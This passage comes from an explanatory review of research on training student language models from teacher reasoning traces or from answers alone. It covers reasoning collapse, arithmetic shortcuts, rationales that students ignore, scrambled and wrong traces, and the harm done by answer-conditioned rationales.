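The general style of the summaries doesn't explain the collapse either. For the R1 experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a model write summaries that resembled OpenAI's in length, headings and first-person prose, and Qwen still scored 24.0 on JEEBench after training on them. The content of the summaries may matter more. The one printed for the vector problem mostly describes what the model is going to do and contains almost no mathematics. A student trained on such text could learn to describe a plan without carrying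 it out. Until someone reads the failed responses to check, the collapse is poor evidence about short training targets in general.

### Why a reasoning model can stop reasoning

Fine-tuning on answers alone poses a more direct risk to models that already write a reasoning trace before each answer. These models write the trace in a marked block. If the training examples contain only answers, the formatting software may still insert the block and leave it empty. The loss then treats the empty block as part of the correct response, which trains the model to skip the trace.

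*Preserving the trace*, a guide from the cloud-computing company Crusoe, describes training Qwen3-4B-Thinking to sort bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. One training target was nine tokens long, including three for an empty reasoning block. After training, none of the model's responses contained any reasoning.

At first the model gives a low probability to closing the reasoning block immediately, so that token adds a lot to the loss, and training reduces the loss by making an empty block more likely. The empty block is probably the easiest part of the data to learn, because it is the same in every example while the labels vary. The training set has no examples in which the model should reason, so the habit can carry over to prompts on other subjects.

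Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found the same effect in its Nova 2 Lite model. *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* describes fine-tuning the model without reasoning traces on three datasets: MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions; CoCoHD, which involves extracting details such as names and dates from congressional hearings; and Invoice-OCR, which involves reading fields from scanned invoices. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same answers preceded by Nova's own reasoning traces. They also gave each model a mathematics test unrelated to its training, on which Nova had scored 70% before fine-tuning. That score and all those in the table come from tests with reasoning switched on.

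| Dataset | Task before | Task after answers | Task after traces and answers | Mathematics after answers | Mathematics after traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 55.4 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 0 | 67.9 |
| CoCoHD | 45.0 | 61.3 | 55.4 | 6.3 | 73.8 |
| Invoice-OCR | 81.4 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 9.6 | 67.1 |

Performance on the intended task improved each time, and on two of the three tasks, training on answers alone worked better than training on Nova's own traces. The damage appeared only in mathematics, so a developer who checked only the intended task would have missed it.

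AWS hypothesizes that the loss trains the model to bypass its reasoning, and another of its experiments supports this. The researchers trained Nova on 10,000 examples from a visual reasoning dataset and varied the share that included reasoning traces. When 75% of the examples had traces, the mathematics score was 66.6%. It fell to 21.7% when half had traces and to 3.3% when a quarter did. At a quarter or less, the median number of reasoning tokens per response was zero.

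Skipped reasoning doesn't explain the whole loss. The original Nova got 12.9% on the mathematics test with its reasoning switched off, and all three models trained on answers scored lower even with reasoning switched on. Fine-tuning must also have harmed them in another way, perhaps by teaching them to answer every prompt in the style of the new task.

The researchers reversed some of the damage by merging, or taking a weighted average of the parameters of the fine-tuned model and the original. Merging brought the CoCoHD model's mathematics score back to 70% and lowered its task score by only two points. It also restored the Invoice-OCR model's mathematics score, but removed nearly all the improvement in reading invoices. The MedMCQA model recovered only to 8.3% in mathematics.

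The order of training also mattered in Boizard and colleagues' experiments. In mathematics, students trained first on reasoning and then on direct answers did no better than those trained only on direct answers, and the smaller ones often did worse.

A milder form of this may explain why R1's answers hurt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model has no separate reasoning block, but it writes out steps when it solves a problem. If R1's finished solutions are terser than Qwen's own, training on them would shorten the written steps that Qwen relied on. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

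### How much of the trace can go?

Training on long reasoning traces takes a lot of compute, and the traces are slow to produce, so researchers have looked for shorter alternatives that work nearly as well. *When Internalization Fails* (Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compares several options on competition mathematics. The teachers were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B.

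The simplest method tested did not change the training, but cut off the student's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens at inference. The student then wrote more after the cut, which offset much of the reduction in tokens. Another method shortened the traces gradually during training so that the student might learn to do the missing steps internally. This works on simple tasks, but it helped little here, where the traces are long and vary a lot.

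Heddaya and colleagues found that the best short target was the text the teacher writes for the reader after it finishes thinking. At equal length, the student learned more from this text than from a generic summary of the reasoning. The R1 "answers" that hurt Qwen in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are the same sort of text, but the two findings are compatible because Heddaya and colleagues compared it with other shortened targets and judged each by accuracy relative to the number of tokens generated. In Zhang and colleagues' data, adding a summary to R1's answer did slightly better than the answer alone, but it also made the target longer.

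*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which compressed traces by summarizing them or extracting parts of them, suggests that students can learn well from much shorter traces. Students kept at least 90% of their original accuracy over a wide range of compression, and then accuracy dropped sharply. Compression hurt accuracy more on mathematics than on general questions, and traces from teachers that reason at length could be compressed further before the drop.

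A developer can also keep the whole response and change which tokens count toward the loss. If a response has 6,000 tokens of reasoning and 300 of answer, about 95% of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe a method called SFTKey that computes the loss only on the answer, so that the longer reasoning doesn't outweigh it. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues did the reverse in *Distilling the Essence* and found that training on the reasoning tokens alone can work when the reasoning already contains the information in the question and the answer. In both methods, unlike in answer-only fine-tuning, the reasoning stays in the student's context during training.

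### Where answers are enough

In a variant of the GPT-5.4 mini experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the synthetic traces from the programming examples and kept them on everything else. The Llama student's score rose from 20.7 to 51.2 on HumanEval+, which tests short Python functions, but fell from 10.0 to 5.3 on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are longer and have more constraints. They give no HumanEval+ score for Llama before fine-tuning, so the higher score may be an improvement over the original model or just less damage from fine-tuning.

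Answers can also be enough when the developer cares about only one task. AWS advises customers who don't need the model's general abilities to train on answers, since reasoning traces made little difference to performance on the intended task. The tasks in AWS's main experiments mostly involved recalling facts or copying details into a fixed format.

Very small students may have trouble learning from long reasoning traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues found that students with 3 billion parameters did better when trained on shorter, simpler chains of reasoning than on long ones. This isn't evidence for training on answers alone. Boizard and colleagues found that students of the same size did benefit from long reasoning on mathematics, though these students had over a million training examples.

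The computation needed to run a student strengthens the case for training on answers. Boizard and colleagues found that switching a student from direct answers to reasoning multiplied the computation per response by about 7 on open-ended tasks and by 10 to 15 on general multiple-choice questions. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter student that uses seven times the computation therefore needs about as much as a 21-billion-parameter student that answers directly, and more than the 14-billion-parameter model it can match. In their tests, a larger model trained on direct answers was always an efficient choice for a given amount of computation. Reasoning became competitive mainly above 7 billion parameters, where the performance of students trained on direct answers began to level off.

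Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*, fine-tuned non-reasoning models on answers written by reasoning models and report consistent improvements across benchmarks. *NaturalThoughts* directly compares training on answers with training on reasoning, using R1 as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. The test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, on which the student scored 29.0% before training.

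| Training text | Accuracy | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 34.0 | 321 |
| Full traces and answers | 37.6 | 8,741 |
| Traces on a random 40% of examples | 36.7 | 9,155 |
| Traces only on difficult questions | 38.9 | 7,562 |

The student trained on answers alone gained 5.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the student trained on full traces, and its responses were one twenty-seventh as long. But it didn't improve when the researchers told it to think carefully. It wrote 541 tokens on average, and its accuracy slipped to 32.4%. The student trained only on traces still wrote more than 5,000 tokens when told to answer directly.

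Students trained on a mixture of the two kinds of example could either answer directly or reason at length. The researchers counted a question as difficult if R1's response disagreed with that of a model that doesn't reason at length. Only 36% of the examples in the resulting mixture had traces. Its student reached 34.5% accuracy when answering directly, in about 800 tokens, and 38.9% when reasoning at length. Given the reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.7, the lead of 1.3 points over full traces may be due to chance, but leaving out almost two thirds of the traces did not visibly reduce accuracy on this test.

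Boizard and colleagues' mixtures were less stable. On mathematics, students trained with reasoning in a quarter to a half of the examples beat those trained only on direct answers, and their responses stayed fairly short. Once the share passed one half, students switched abruptly to reasoning at length. Boizard and colleagues had mixed the examples without regard to difficulty, so the data did not indicate which questions called for reasoning.

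## Do students trained on answers learn shortcuts?

Benchmark scores measure only how many answers are right, so they don't show whether a student is carrying out a procedure or using a shortcut. One way to tell is to change the question in a way that doesn't affect the procedure. A student that relies on a shortcut does well on the familiar form but badly on the changed one. For example, the rounding trick works for 17 × 24 but fails for 18 × 23, although long multiplication is the same for both.

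A student's accuracy can drop on changed questions even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because those questions may also be harder or rarer in the training data. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch, so that they know exactly what was in the training data, and then examine the models' internal computation.

### Arithmetic with named variables

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, a small language model, on problems of one to five steps, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the value of the last variable without writing out any steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 22, and a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

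In the first experiment, the equations always appeared in the order a person would calculate them. The model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had never seen problems that long.

In the second experiment, the training problems listed their equations in varied orders. Accuracy was still 100% on two-step problems but fell to 87% on three steps, 57% on four and 43% on five, even when the test equations were in the natural order. Reversing or shuffling the test equations made little further difference. Whether the problem subtracted a variable from a number affected accuracy much more.

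The example above shows why. One solver works out each variable in turn, while another ignores the variables and adds the numbers with their signs.

| Problem | Tracking the variables | Combining the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b | a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 | 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 |
| a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b | a = 8, b = −5, which wraps to 18, c = 22 | 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15 |

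In the second problem, the minus sign applies to everything that went into a. The second solver could still get the right answer by flipping the signs of 6 and 2, but to know which signs to flip, it would have to work out which variables depend on which. The model's accuracy fell as the shortcut predicts. These are its scores with the equations in the natural order:

| Subtracted variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
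|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step problems | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| Four-step problems | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| Five-step problems | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

This pattern is not visible in the average of 43% on five-step problems. Each step after the first had a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable, so about 32% of these problems had no subtracted variables. Those problems contribute about 29 of the 43 percentage points.

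Lack of practice seems unlikely to explain the failures, even though only about 0.4% of five-step problems subtract a variable at all four opportunities. The model from the first experiment learned from the same mix of additions and subtractions, and its accuracy changed only slightly as the number of subtracted variables rose.

Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to examine the models. They ran a model on two slightly different problems and copied some of its internal values from the second run into the first. If this lowers the model's score for the right answer, the copied values matter. In the model trained on a fixed order, the important values were at the end of each equation, and they moved to deeper layers with each step. When the researchers changed the early numbers but kept the result of the second step the same, the effect faded after that step. The later positions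 must have held the result of the second step, not the original numbers.

For the varied-order case, they examined a larger, pretrained GPT-2 because the model trained from scratch was too inaccurate. On three-step problems, the pretrained model's answer depended on the numbers and hardly at all on the variable names, except where the problem subtracted a variable. The model seems to have combined numbers directly where it could and looked up a variable only where it had to.

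More training data helped. Training on ten times as many five-step problem templates raised the larger model's accuracy on problems with four subtracted variables from 25% to 47%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the underlying flaw remains, but 47% is about eleven times the rate of guessing.

They also tested four large models from 2024, telling them to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better than that on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. These models had learned from plenty of written reasoning, so their results are evidence about answering without written steps, but don't isolate the effect of training on answers alone.

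### Real steps inside the network

The title of the paper by Lin and colleagues overstates its results, since their first model did compute step by step. But that model had an easier task. Each equation used the result of the previous one, so the model never had to check the variable names.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found step-by-step computation in models that did have to follow names from one fact to the next. They trained small models on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer with a name straight away, and the test questions combined the facts in new ways.

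| Relations to follow | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Three | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| Four | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

Each extra relation in a question required about ten times as many training questions. Training on 1 million four-relation questions gave only 6.3% accuracy. Most of the increase came from the number of possible combinations. When the first two relations were the same in every question, 20,000 four-relation questions were enough.

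The successful models looked up the people in order, the first in shallow layers and the later ones in deeper layers. A longer chain therefore needs a deeper network as well as more data. Training on easier questions before harder ones greatly reduced the data needed, but the amount still grew with each relation added to the chain.

A model can also learn every fact and still fail to combine them. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on all the individual facts about 1,000 entities, but the multi-step training questions covered only 90% of those entities. The test questions covered the other 10%. One model learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write the steps first.

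| Task | Answers only | Steps and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four | 4% | 83% |
| Follow two relations | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

Both models scored 100% on all five tasks for the familiar entities. Writing out the steps let the model follow two relations because each lookup then started from a name in the text, as in the individual facts. The steps didn't help with the last task, where the model usually listed the right candidates for each condition but couldn't find the entity on both lists.

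Yao and colleagues' models had practiced combining facts about the same people, so their test was easier than the one that produced the zero for following two relations. This difference explains why the results seem to contradict each other. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) separated facts that the model had practiced combining from facts it had only seen on their own. The model first memorized the training data, then learned to answer new combinations of facts that it had already seen in two-step questions. Much later, it could also answer questions whose first step used a fact it had only seen on its own, but it never learned to do this for the second step.

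Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the text. In their format, a question about Jennifer's instructor and a question about the teacher of Jennifer's instructor begin with the same tokens, so the model's internal state after those tokens is identical. Learning the single fact therefore also prepares the model for the first step. The second step has no such overlap, so the model must be trained on each fact in that position. Even the first-step success appeared when 80% of the facts were also used in two-step training questions, but not when 50% or 30% were.

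### Taking the written steps away

A developer who wants fast answers can train a student on written steps and then remove them, so that the student has to do the work internally. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, did this by distilling a teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The method has three stages:

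1. A student learns to give the answer from a selection of the hidden states that the teacher has while writing its steps.
2. A second network, the emulator, learns to predict those hidden states from the question alone.
3. The researchers join the two networks and train them together on the answers.

Training with distilled hidden states raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%. The smaller GPT-2, with 12 layers instead of 24, reached only 10%, which suggests that it had too few layers for the calculation. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where GPT-2 Medium scored 17% after training on answers, 22% with distilled hidden states and 44% with written steps.

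Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a simpler method. The student first learns to write the full steps. The researchers then delete a few tokens from the start of the steps after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remain. After this training, the smallest GPT-2 could multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with 0% after training on answers alone. It answered 11 times as fast as a model that wrote out the steps.

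The reasoning steps have to be removed slowly. Deleting eight tokens per pass worked for seven-digit numbers, but deleting 16 did not. The steps for nine-digit numbers are about 246 tokens long, so removing them at the slower rate takes around 31 passes. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random starting point, and one of them failed. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not internalize all the steps, though it kept over 70% accuracy with some of them removed.

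On GSM8K, the benefit depended on the model:

| Model | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Word problems vary more than multiplication, where the same sequence of operations works every time. This fits what Heddaya and colleagues found, that gradual shortening helped little when reasoning traces were long and varied. Later methods differ in how closely they supervise the hidden steps. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut supervises them with only the answer, CODI uses the whole chain, and SIM-CoT supervises each step, which makes training more stable.

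Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined what a network learns when the written reasoning is gradually removed during training, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* A two-layer model trained this way multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly, while the same model trained only on answers stayed below 1% accuracy. A 12-layer model trained only on answers did no better. The successful model computed products of single digits, stored them at earlier positions in the text and retrieved the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. The failed model learned the first and last few digits but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products.

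Bai and colleagues also trained a model on answers while training it to represent the running sum internally. It learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written steps, but the running sum is itself an intermediate result, so this model too was trained on more than the answers. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the usual format. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbors, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

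### When a student ignores its own rationale

A student trained on rationales can still learn shortcuts. It can learn to write a plausible rationale while choosing its answer from the question alone. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about why someone took a swimsuit to a ski resort. The right answer is "to swim in a heated pool", which a student can find by matching "swimsuit" with "swim".

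Shortcuts can be temporary. Pengmei and colleagues trained models on written steps for comparison and sorting tasks, and the models began to give correct answers before they could write the correct steps. The gap was larger for harder tasks, and it closed with further training.

Work from 2023 and 2024 tried to prevent the problem in student models that are small and old by current standards. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) first checked 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. For example, when asked why a person with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, one teacher model answered that the back is part of the body and not a fruit. Such rationales do little to help a student model predict the answer.

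When the teacher writes a rationale for the right answer, their method favors words that would be less likely if the answer were wrong or missing. The student also trains on rationales for wrong answers, labeled as counterfactual, and has to give the wrong answer that each rationale supports. The same question then leads to different answers depending on the rationale, so the student can't choose between them from the question alone.

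Wang and colleagues tested whether a student used its rationale by replacing half the rationale's tokens at random. The accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales fell by only 1.1 points on a commonsense test, so the student had largely ignored its rationales. Students trained with the new method lost more accuracy when tokens were replaced, and were about as accurate on the original task. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales.

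The researchers also measured how much a student's rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. This is a weaker test because a rationale that gives away the answer scores well even if the student chose the answer before writing it.

Dai and colleagues compared several ways of training a student model, LLaMA2-7B, with ChatGPT as the teacher. The training questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last column shows the average score on four sets of multiple-choice questions from other sources.

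| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.5% | 47.4% |
| Rationales and answers | 54.2% | 38.8% |
| *SCOTT* | 42.4% | 27.9% |
| Cascaded distillation | 59.4% | 47.2% |

Training on ordinary rationales improved accuracy on familiar tasks but lowered it on unfamiliar ones. Answer-only students therefore did better on the unfamiliar tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned shortcuts. But multiple-choice questions often allow shortcuts, such as word matching, that may carry over from one test to another.

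Cascaded distillation, the method that Dai and colleagues propose, trains the student separately to write a rationale $r$ for a question $q$ and to give an answer $a$ from the two together. The loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(r \mid q) - \alpha \log p_\theta(a \mid q, r)$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.3 for the results in the table. They argue that the split keeps students from settling on an answer before they reason. But the ordinary loss is the sum of the same two terms, and the student sees the question in the answer step either way. The main differences are the weights and the treatment of the phrase that separates the rationale from the answer. Doing both parts in a single computation worked less well, and the reason is unclear.

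Dai and colleagues also asked students for an immediate answer and compared it with the answer they gave after writing a rationale. On easy science questions where the immediate answer was right, the student trained on ordinary rationales was still right after reasoning only 58.1% of the time, so writing a rationale often made it abandon a right answer. With cascaded distillation, the figure was 71.4%. The difference doesn't establish how much the immediate answer influences the rationale, since a generally more accurate student would also get a higher figure.

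### Shortcut or efficient method?

Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on the questions the student is supposed to handle, not on whether the student writes out the steps. The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues studied writes no steps, but it combines the right digits for every pair of numbers, so it isn't using a shortcut. Adding up the numbers in a chain of equations is also valid when no variable is subtracted, and it is quicker than working out each variable. It is a shortcut only because the task also includes problems where a variable is subtracted.

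Looking inside a model can help, but finding an intermediate result there doesn't show that the model uses it. Before their model could answer any new two-step questions, Ye and colleagues could already read the intermediate entity from its hidden state 92% of the time. As a stronger test, they copied that hidden state into a different question. If the model uses the intermediate entity, it should apply the second question's final relation to the entity from the first. The model often did this once it could answer new combinations.

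A student's internal method doesn't have to match its teacher's steps, and some students trained on direct solutions find better strategies than their teachers. In the experiment with distilled hidden states, Deng and colleagues could at first translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. They could no longer do this after the final stage of training, but GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on word problems had risen from 9.4% to 21.9%. The model may have found a more efficient method or a shortcut, and we can't tell which from its score on ordinary word problems.

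## Which properties of a rationale make it a good lesson?

A rationale can improve a student even if the student never learns the reasoning in it, because it also exposes the student to relevant words and facts and gives the student more text to write before answering. Some researchers have tried to separate these effects by deliberately damaging rationales. Others have changed what the writer knew when writing them.

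### Scrambled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a rationale for each question after seeing the correct option. In the training text, the researchers put the rationale either before or after the answer, and in some versions they shuffled its words. GPT-2 reached these accuracies on the three sets of questions:

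| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

The other two students, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, showed the same pattern. A student that gives its answer first can stop there, so a rationale that comes afterwards can't guide the answer. The rationale must have helped during training, probably by teaching the student which words connect a question to its answer. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, the useful word in the rationale is "strength", wherever it appears in the sentence.

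Order matters when the rationale comes first, because the student then has to write the rationale and base its answer on it. QuaRel questions have only two options, so 32.9% is worse than guessing. Some of the students' responses probably contained no usable answer.

Masking words had similar effects. When the rationale came after the answer, students kept some advantage over answer-only training until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, but when it came first, masking 60% left them worse off than answer-only training. GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA when the rationale kept only the words that most influenced the answer, about the same as with the full rationale. With words chosen using Word2Vec, an older measure of similarity in meaning, it scored 63.8%, hardly better than with no rationale. Adding meaningless tokens before the answer also helped GPT-2 a little, up to about 11 tokens,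 but it never did as well as with real rationales.

A student can often answer questions like these by association, without intermediate results, but the last step of long multiplication depends on numbers from the earlier steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rationales for long calculations.

### Wrong traces with right answers

Shuffling makes a rationale unreadable. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) instead made readable but false traces. Their student models answered questions about a supplied passage. One passage lists a man's jobs with their dates, and the question asks who else he worked for while he was at Haigazian University. A correct trace names the relation between the dates ("during") and quotes the line about his job at the History Museum of Armenia. A wrong trace names a different relation and quotes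 an irrelevant job, but the correct answer still comes after it.

A rule-based program wrote both kinds of trace, so the researchers knew which were correct. The students were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Training text | CoTemp QA, Qwen | CoTemp QA, Llama | MARCO, Qwen | MARCO, Llama | bAbI, Qwen | bAbI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 60.3% | 44.7% | 3.4% | 33.4% | 97.9% | 96.5% |
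| Correct traces and answers | 52.9% | 39.6% | 26.3% | 33.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Wrong traces and answers | 63.9% | 45.6% | 20.3% | 28.9% | 95.2% | 86.2% |

On CoTemp QA, both students did best after training on wrong traces. Correct traces worked best on MARCO, and answers alone worked best on bAbI. The advantage of wrong traces may be limited to small students. A larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 82.9% on CoTemp QA after training on answers alone, 82.0% after correct traces and 79.3% after wrong ones.

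Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the form of the traces and ignored their meaning. Students can easily do this because they still see the passage when they answer. They produced both a correct trace and a correct solution on only 28% of the test problems, partly because they often wrote wrong traces. On bAbI, Llama answered correctly after a wrong trace on 71.5% of the problems and after a correct trace on 22.6%. The researchers also found no statistical link between the accuracy of traces and of answers, but they ran this test on students trained on wrong traces, where the training data had deliberately broken that link.

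They also compared these simple rule-based traces with DeepSeek-R1's own long traces on CoTemp QA. R1's traces produced the most accurate student in all but one case, and the rule-based traces produced the least accurate. In a study with 100 participants, however, R1's traces received the worst ratings of the four kinds tested, averaging 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort. The rule-based traces scored above 4.5 on every question about interpretability. A developer therefore can't choose training traces by how clear they seem to people. These results don't show that being hard to read makes a trace a better lesson, because R1's traces also differ in length and content.

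Correct steps matter more when the student has to calculate its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that training on valid traces substantially improved accuracy on out-of-distribution arithmetic word problems. However, even students trained only on valid traces wrote invalid ones as problems got longer. The share of their correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. These invalid traces could look plausible and have correct arithmetic, but still not derive the answer from the given problem.

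### Showing the writer the answer

How a rationale is written also affects how well a model learns from it, even when every step and the answer are right.

When developers keep only the rationales that reach the correct answer, they lose the hardest problems, which the model never solves. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) keeps these problems by giving the model the correct answer when it fails and prompting it to write a rationale that justifies that answer, called an answer-conditioned rationale. It then fine-tunes the model on these rationales and the ones that reached the correct answer without help, and repeats the process. This improved the models' symbolic and natural-language reasoning, and many later methods have also used answer-conditioned rationales.

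In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from training on reasoning written by a model that had been shown the answer. They had Qwen3-8B, which already writes reasoning traces, produce its own training data for 935 mathematics problems. One prompt gave only the problem, and the resulting traces were called "blind". The other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer, used the same problems in both sets, and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

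On MATH-500, the model scored 95.2% before this training, 95.1% after blind traces and 78.9% after answer-conditioned traces. The 16.2-point gap between the two kinds of traces is an average over three runs, which ranged from 15.6 to 16.6. The gap was 4.9 points on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 27.2 points on the harder AIME competition, though that test had only 60 problems. Within MATH-500, the gap was zero on the easiest level and about 20 points on the hardest two.

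The answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To check whether length caused the damage, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, keeping the correct answer, and trained another copy on the results. That copy scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

They then kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction:

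| Instruction to the writer | MATH-500 after training | Gap to blind traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reason toward the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| "Final-check", a neutral instruction | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| "Out-of-band", a neutral instruction | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore came from asking the writer to reason toward the answer, and seeing the answer did little damage by itself. The true gaps for the two neutral versions may be a point or two larger, because those versions used a slightly different training set-up, under which a blind copy scored 96.2% in one run.

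### Knowledge the student won't have

The student learns to imitate text whose writer had information that the student won't have. Suppose the writer's prompt for 17 × 24 already contains the answer, 408. Its trace might begin with "This should come to 408" and then work through the partial products, 340 and 68. The writer could copy 408 from its prompt. The student can't, but the loss still trains it to write the number before any of the steps. The steps then come too late to help it produce the number, so the trace is no better than a bare answer at that point.

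This answer-first order also worked best for Wadhwa and colleagues, whose students could pick an option without writing out steps. But on a hard competition problem, a student that states its answer early will often be guessing.

A filter for correct answers can't remove the problem. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the rationale and $y$ for the correct answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a rationale once we know that it led to $y$:

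$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If a model writes traces without seeing $y$ and the developer keeps every trace that reaches $y$, the kept traces follow this formula. Filtering doesn't change the relative frequencies of the traces that reach $y$, so the common ones are those the model often writes unaided. Traces written with $y$ in the prompt need not follow the formula. The model may frequently write traces that it would almost never write unaided, and the filter keeps them because they end in the right answer.

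To look for this, Lee and colleagues measured the share of traces that stated the correct answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. It was 26.6% for blind traces, since some problems are easy enough to solve quickly and then check. It was 47.4% for answer-conditioned traces and 36.0% when the model was told to derive the answer from scratch.

They then split the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a separate copy on each group. To control for possible differences between the problems in the two groups, they also trained separate copies on the blind traces for each group's problems.

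| Problems | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-answer group | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Late-answer group | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

Over three runs, the early-answer traces lowered accuracy by about 17 points more than the late-answer ones, after allowing for differences between the problems. In another test, the researchers deleted the line in each early-answer trace that first stated the answer, usually about 1.4% of the text, and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. So most of the damage came from that line, though the late-answer traces also did some harm.

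The damaged student also gave no usable answer within about 32,000 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on blind traces. On problems that both students finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. It had trained on shorter traces than the other student but wrote traces about 29% longer. This might be because it guesses a wrong answer early and then keeps searching for valid steps to that answer, which don't exist. Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

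The student also learned to answer early. It gave its answer within the first fifth of the trace 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the blind student. But its traces were longer, so the first fifth covered more text. With a cutoff at a fixed number of characters instead, on problems that all the students solved, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) provides more direct evidence that writers justify the answer they see. It replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. Teachers that relied on a supplied answer ended at the wrong answer four to five times as often as teachers guided by a learned prompt. Their students also improved less at mathematics, gaining an average of 0.3 points compared with 8.1 for students of the teachers guided by a learned prompt.

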